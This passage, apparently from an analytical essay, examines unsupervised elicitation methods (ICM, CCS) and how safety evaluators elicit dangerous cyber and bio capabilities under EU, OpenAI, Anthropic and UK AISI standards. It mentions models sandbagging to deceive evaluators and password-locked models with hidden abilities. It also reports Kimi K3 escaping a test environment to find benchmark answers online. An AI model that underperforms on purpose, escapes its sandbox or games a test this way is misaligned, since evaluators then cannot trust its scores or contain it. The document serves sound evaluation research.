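| Author's gender | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than the dataset's training labels, which came from one person per example. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet into an assistant using only ICM's judgments of which replies were better. In ratings by another Anthropic model, its average score matched that of a version trained with human judgments. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

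Wen and colleagues' results were so good that they suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with files that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced it independently with different code. They also adjusted α based on how quickly the search ran, not on accuracy. The search therefore doesn't seem to have used the answer key. Llama could still have seen the answers during training, since its training data isn't public and may include the benchmarks. Memorized answers would also be good predictors of one another. Memorization doesn't explain the results on the data for the Claude assistant, however, if that data was certainly absent from the base model's training data, as Wen and colleagues say.

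In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. Models learned less from these labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better match the model's own understanding of the task, including where that understanding is wrong.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also includes a task that ICM should fail. The task was to choose the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance. It can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent enough for the task description to bring them out. This limit is fair, because nobody could infer such a preference from the question. But salience also determines which of the many possible coherent sets of labels ICM finds, so the method works only to the extent that the salient concept matches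 the one the evaluator wants.

### Why coherent answers are often right

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the correct answers come from if nobody supplies them. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability according to the pretrained model. In one of their examples, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for a burger alone (0.3, against 0.35 for mustard and 0.35 for anything else), and likewise for fries, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers. The most coherent set of answers can therefore differ from the one made by picking the most likely answer to each question separately.

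On this account, pretraining has already supplied the supervision. The model learned from text that was mostly coherent and often true, and the search draws on what it learned. The method works when the model's probabilities closely approximate how the right answers relate to one another.

The guarantee applies to coherence combined with some correct labels, and it depends on how coherent the correct answers are according to the model. If the model assigns the correct answers a low joint probability, the guarantee becomes weak or empty. An evaluator can't confirm that the correct answers to a set of questions are coherent in this sense without knowing them. The theory explains past successes and predicts failures, but it doesn't let an evaluator certify a new case from coherence alone.

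Qiu and colleagues compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's name for adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Philosophers have worried that beliefs which all support one another are circular. ICM has this structure, because its labels help to predict one another. In ethics, where people disagree about what a correct answer would be, mutual support may be the best standard available. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments partly because an answer key for them is so hard to construct. Questions about arithmetic or the capital of Australia have correct answers, so a set of answers to them can fit together perfectly and still be false.

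### Tests where truth doesn't stand out

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier experiments used unusually favorable data. In the standard datasets, no other feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time.

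Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues used a method on these tests that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples, then sees its own labels in the prompt and labels the examples again. They report that *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested CCS, other probes, and probes trained on correct labels for much easier questions.

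When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions reduced accuracy less. The methods failed most clearly on political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, where the two labels were unrelated. Even when the prompt was about whether the statements were accurate, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy.

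The methods also had trouble when true and false examples were unevenly distributed, in a test that involved detecting malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only a probe trained on labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, did reasonably well, and only with the larger of two models. In the third test, the methods were about as confident about solutions to mathematics problems as about political opinions, such as claims about what governments ought to do.

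Some of these datasets are artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and better methods may handle them. The team tried combining several probes, and combining consistency with labels for easy questions. These combinations sometimes helped, but none was reliable.

### What consistency takes for granted

CCS meets Boghossian's requirement to avoid semantic terms only in a narrow sense. Its loss contains only numbers, and a program can add "Yes" and "No" to a question without using their meanings. But researchers chose those words because they mean opposite things. Someone could minimize the same loss with unrelated words such as "Banana" and "Shed", and nobody would interpret the result as truth.

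ICM's rules depend more openly on meaning. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues used the rule that two different answers to a question can't both be true. But one of its questions asks for cities that get less rain than Boston, and many answers to that are true. The rule is wrong for this question, and a person has to understand the question to notice.

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to decide which of CCS's two groups is the true one, so that even this step doesn't use the answer key. If two statements belong to different groups, joining them with "and" must give a false statement, and joining them with "or" must give a true one. But this assumes that the model uses "and" to mean *and*. If we swap true with false and "and" with "or" everywhere, the same logical rules still hold. The test therefore depends on what a word means to the model, which is the kind of fact that Boghossian wanted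 a theory to explain.

These assumptions do little harm when the claim is about task success. An evaluator has to understand the question well enough to know that "yes" and "no" conflict, but doesn't have to know which is right. For example, someone can understand the Riemann hypothesis without knowing whether it is true. Consistency can expose an error without an answer key, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

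Consistency doesn't meet Boghossian's other requirement, that the conditions exclude error. A model trained on texts that always called Sydney the capital of Australia might label "The Australian parliament meets in Sydney" true and "Canberra is the capital" false. These labels don't contradict each other, and each makes the other more probable, so CCS and ICM could both give them excellent scores. The methods could reveal the mistake only if it conflicted with something else the model had learned.

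A method for finding out what a model believes should report its false beliefs, so a wrong answer isn't always a defect in the method. This makes accuracy an ambiguous measure of success. If a probe's output is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the probe may have found the wrong feature, or it may have correctly identified a false belief. The output is scored as wrong in both cases, so an evaluator needs other evidence of what the model believes, such as how it plans a trip to the Australian parliament.

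In practice, salience selects among the candidates that consistency can't distinguish. Naturalness has the same role in Lewis's reply to the skeptic, but here the criterion is what stands out in the model rather than what seems natural to people. An evaluator can measure some forms of salience without correct answers, for example by finding the direction in which activations vary most. But Alice's opinion or a statement's politics can be more salient than the statement's truth.

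The best evidence for these methods comes from tests in which researchers consult the answer key only after the methods have produced their labels. ICM's labels let a model reach 90.9% on TruthfulQA, and the search itself could not have taken those answers from the key. This result supports conclusions about the test questions and similar ones. Extending those conclusions to questions nobody can answer requires assuming that truth is as salient there as it was in the test. Canavan and colleagues warn that if this assumption is false, the failure may go unnoticed, because there are no correct labels to reveal it.

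## Capability claims in safety evaluations

Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Evaluators usually know what success would look like, but not how much the most skilled user will get out of the model. A model that fails when given one short prompt may succeed for someone who gives it tools, lets it work for hours and picks the best of fifty attempts.

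Governments use strong elicitation in safety evaluations. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models. According to the institute, elicitation can improve performance about as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute. Attackers can get that improvement without training anything, so an evaluation that leaves out elicitation could badly underestimate the danger.

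### How much elicitation is enough

In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The part that covers the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to reduce the risk of under-elicitation (failing to bring out what a model can do) and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by doing badly on purpose. At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and test the model with the kinds of tools its users will have. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also provides for access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

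Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, evaluators similarly try to elicit about as much capability from a model as the attackers OpenAI is worried about could. They use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. A scaffold, or harness, is a program that runs a model repeatedly, gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could.

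Anthropic has moved away from fixed numerical standards for elicitation. Its 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a dangerous threshold. In October 2024, it replaced these figures with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", because specific methods can become outdated. It also acknowledged then that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, although it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) commits the company to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and publishing what it finds, but contains no explicit standard for elicitation.

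The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what Google DeepMind did when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. On machine-learning research, it had either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. The list doesn't include a rule for deciding when this effort was enough. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it reviewed from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

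An outsider could check some of these standards more easily than others:

| Standard | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission: state-of-the-art techniques | Try recently published techniques and see whether the score rises | Techniques nobody has published |
| European Commission: match misuse actors | Give outside teams the same skills, time and money, and see whether any beats the score | Attackers with unusual talent or luck |
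| OpenAI: "best presently-available scaffolds" | Rerun the test with competing scaffolds | Scaffolds that people build later |
| Anthropic, 2023: 1% of compute | Inspect the company's records | Whether it spent the compute well |

A company could follow the 1% rule fully and still elicit badly. Matching the attacker is a more relevant standard, but outsiders can only show that a company failed to meet it. They can do this by beating the company's reported score, but if no outside team beats it, the company may still have missed something.

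METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for testing risks from autonomous AI systems, with guidance on the gap between the capabilities evaluators elicit and those others might elicit (METR, 2024). METR warns that evaluators may also overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss some failures as spurious, meaning that the failures don't reflect a real limit of the model. A second evaluator could check these decisions by classifying the same failures without seeing the first one's verdicts.

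Requiring evaluators to match attackers also avoids defining good elicitation conditions as whichever ones produce correct answers, because evaluators can describe an attacker's skill, time, money and access without mentioning the model's outputs. But the resulting claim is about a particular kind of user. A model might be able to help a team of experts working for a year but not a novice working for a weekend.

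### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

Let C be the set of background conditions that count as fair. The two claims are then:

The model can do X: for at least one c in C, the model reliably does X.

The model cannot do X: for no c in C does the model reliably do X.

Evaluators can establish the first claim by finding one set of conditions under which the model succeeds. To establish the second by testing alone, they would have to try every set of conditions in C. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Evaluators also have to specify what C excludes, such as prompts that already contain complete instructions for the attack.

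Limiting computation can easily lead an evaluation to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a capability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. None of the models UK AISI tested could complete the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If the institute had used the 2.5-million-token cap it had set for shorter cybersecurity tasks, it would have concluded that none of these models could complete the attack.

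A model that fails every task in a test may still be able to succeed on some similar tasks. In mid-2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, zero successes would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only under the test's conditions, and the rate could be higher with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

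Developers sometimes claim only that they cannot rule out a capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the higher of its two danger levels. This describes the evidence and can be true whether or not the model has the capability. It still has consequences, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at that level. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

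OpenAI's framework allows an internal safety group to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model's scores fall below thresholds OpenAI set beforehand. But the company also calls any one elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". These positions are consistent only if the thresholds are far enough below the dangerous level to allow for whatever the elicitation missed.

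### Substitutes for an exhaustive search

Evaluators can claim that nobody with a given budget is likely to get a model to help with an attack, which is a narrower claim than that the model cannot help. They can test it by recruiting teams with that budget to try. Suppose 30 teams all fail. If each team had a 1% chance of success, all 30 would still fail 74% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against a 1% chance. Yet if 1,000 attackers each had that chance, about ten would succeed, and one of them could publish the method for everyone else. A claim about attackers with a limited budget should therefore also state how many attackers it covers.

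A safety margin leaves room for what evaluators missed. Anthropic's old margin was sixfold, but UK AISI estimates that elicitation can improve a model by as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would. If evaluators had overlooked a technique that powerful, it could have used up the whole margin. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure partly because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a margin was needed.

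Trends in scores can show whether more effort still improves results. UK AISI now measures success at several token budgets and treats the score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest one. On its shorter cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget. UK AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding where extra compute stops helping models solve harder tasks.

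A flat curve can mislead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that extra compute may be useless for a task, or the evaluation may have prevented the model from using it. For example, a scaffold that deletes the model's notes every hour could produce a flat curve even if the model would do much better with those notes. Evaluators can trust a flat curve more when scores level off at about the same point across several scaffolds, prompts and kinds of fine-tuning.

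A budget that was once large enough can also become too small. UK AISI observes that, until recently, extra budget seldom changed the results of cybersecurity tests because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of it. OpenAI accordingly promises to monitor elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. Retesting is useful when a company runs a model on its own servers, since it can restrict access if the model proves more dangerous than earlier tests showed. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, so its evaluators have to allow in advance for techniques that don't exist yet.

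### Choosing conditions by their success

Evaluators try different scaffolds and prompts and keep the ones that lead to a successful attack. As with other task-success claims, choosing the conditions by success isn't circular, because evaluators fix the task and the test of success beforehand. For instance, a program might check whether the model has read a file on a protected server, and what counts as reading that file doesn't depend on what any model does under ideal conditions.

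Attackers can make many attempts and use one that works, because a working attack is easy to recognize, as a valid proof is when you have a proof checker. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at cybersecurity challenges and counted a success if any of them worked. The resulting success rate is a fair estimate of what a patient attacker could achieve with the model.

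The same kind of score is harder to interpret in biology. Anthropic reported results on long virology questions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had five attempts. An evaluator can check the attempts against an answer key, but a novice with five different answers about handling a virus may have no way to tell which is correct. An expert might pick out the right one. UK AISI counts the ability to assess a model's outputs as one of the ways attackers differ. The best-of-five score could be a reasonable cautious upper estimate, but it overstates what the model would do for a novice.

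Under strong elicitation, a model can also pass a test without doing the task. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Its success on those questions would have been poor evidence that it could answer them itself, though the escape was good evidence of a different ability. The EU chapter provides for evaluators to have the resources to look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. If they examine only the failures, every correction will raise the estimate. Some evaluators may accept this bias because underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, but they should disclose it when they report the score.

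A model that reliably breaks into new test servers can break into servers of that kind. This doesn't establish that it understands how the software works or follows a general method for finding flaws. It may have learned many separate patterns that cover the servers in the test, as the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B covered most short sums. Servers of that kind are at risk either way, but the difference matters for predicting how the model would do against an unfamiliar kind of software, which requires testing it on that software. Nor is a model harmless just because it doesn't "really" understand chemistry or computer security.

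### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the text and the reinforcement-learning tasks used in training, while keeping general coding skills. It then compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts, on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin gives scores for two other models as well. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21:

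| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages match what a 21-task test would give, though a larger test could produce the same figures. If there were only 21 tasks, the drop from 90.5% to 81% would be a difference of two tasks. Two equally good models that each had a six-in-seven chance of succeeding on each task would differ by at least two tasks about half the time, or less often if most tasks were either very easy or very hard. The drop would therefore be weak evidence that the cuts had any effect. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is far too large to be luck, so the rest of the new training seems to have added much more hacking ability than the cuts prevented.

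If the drop is real, "lost" is still a slightly inaccurate word for it, because the released model never had the extra training. The simplest way to test whether better elicitation would let it match the other version is to give both more attempts and larger token budgets. If the released model began to solve the tasks that only the other version had solved, it could do them all along, but less reliably. The experiment would also need harder tasks, because with enough attempts both versions might solve nearly everything on the present test, and the gap would close for that reason alone.

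Fine-tuning would be more informative. Experimenters could train the released model on a few demonstrations of attacks on one type of flaw, then test it on other types. Greenblatt and colleagues used this design on password-locked models, which they knew to have the hidden ability. If the released model's scores rose to about 90% on types of flaw that the demonstrations didn't cover, removing material from its training data had probably made an existing ability harder to reach. If they rose only on the type covered, the demonstrations had probably taught the model something it lacked. Giving Kimi K3 the same demonstrations would show how much they can teach a weaker model. Putting the removed material back into training wouldn't show whether the released model already had the ability, because it could learn the ability from that material.

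Whether fine-tuning reveals an old ability or adds a new one matters much less for the danger to the public. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, and attackers care how much data, skill and money it takes to get from 81% to 90.5%. OpenAI's rule about fine-tuning models before releasing their weights would require evaluators to measure this. Moonshot's comparison of the two versions doesn't measure it, because it leaves out what users can do to the model afterward.

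### Comparing one model with another

Moonshot's aim was comparative, in that it said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On its own test, the version without the cuts beat DeepSeek's open model by perhaps a single task, and the released version fell short of it by the same amount. With differences this small, the choice of scaffold could decide whether a model appears to extend the frontier.

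HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, compares models by giving them all the same prompt. Harding and Sharadin object that one prompt may suit some models better than others, and urge evaluators to compare each model under the conditions that are best for it. Suppose model A scores 70% with a shared prompt and model B scores 60%, but with the best prompt for each, A scores 72% and B scores 85%. Model B has the greater capability, although model A is the better choice for someone who has to use the shared prompt.

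Token budgets affect comparisons in the same way. UK AISI estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less, so the gap between old and new models grew with the budget. Among models released over the past year, the estimated upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Giving every model the same small budget therefore hides more of what the newer models can do.

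Under the EU's AI code of practice, a developer may skip independent outside evaluations if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A more capable model could meet this condition if the token budget is so small that both models run out on the hard tasks. The European Commission requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error but gives no figure. Comparing the models at several token budgets would be a better safeguard than comparing them at one.

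Giving every model its best conditions is difficult in practice because evaluators rarely put equal effort into finding them for each model. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, describes how the company compared the model with others on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own scaffold and reported each competitor's best score across scaffolds. This comparison may still favor Kimi K3, even though it uses the competitors' best scores, because a company can adjust its scaffold to its own model for months, while a competitor's best score depends on which scaffolds people happen to have tried. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Moonshot also reported that Kimi K3 scored 67.3 with a scaffold the company had not built, which helps readers judge how much Moonshot's own scaffold contributed.

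In the government test of Kimi K3, according to TechInformed, the evaluators turned off the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. They gave Kimi K3 only some of the evaluations because of how it was hosted, so their overall estimate for it was less certain. Turning off safeguards is right for comparing what the models can do, but it doesn't show which model an ordinary user could more easily misuse.

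An evaluator could search equally hard for each model's best setup by allowing the same number of trial prompts and scaffolds, the same working hours and the same range of token budgets, then scoring each model's best setup on new tasks. This still favors models the evaluator already knows well, but it lets readers see how much of one model's lead remains after equal effort on the other.
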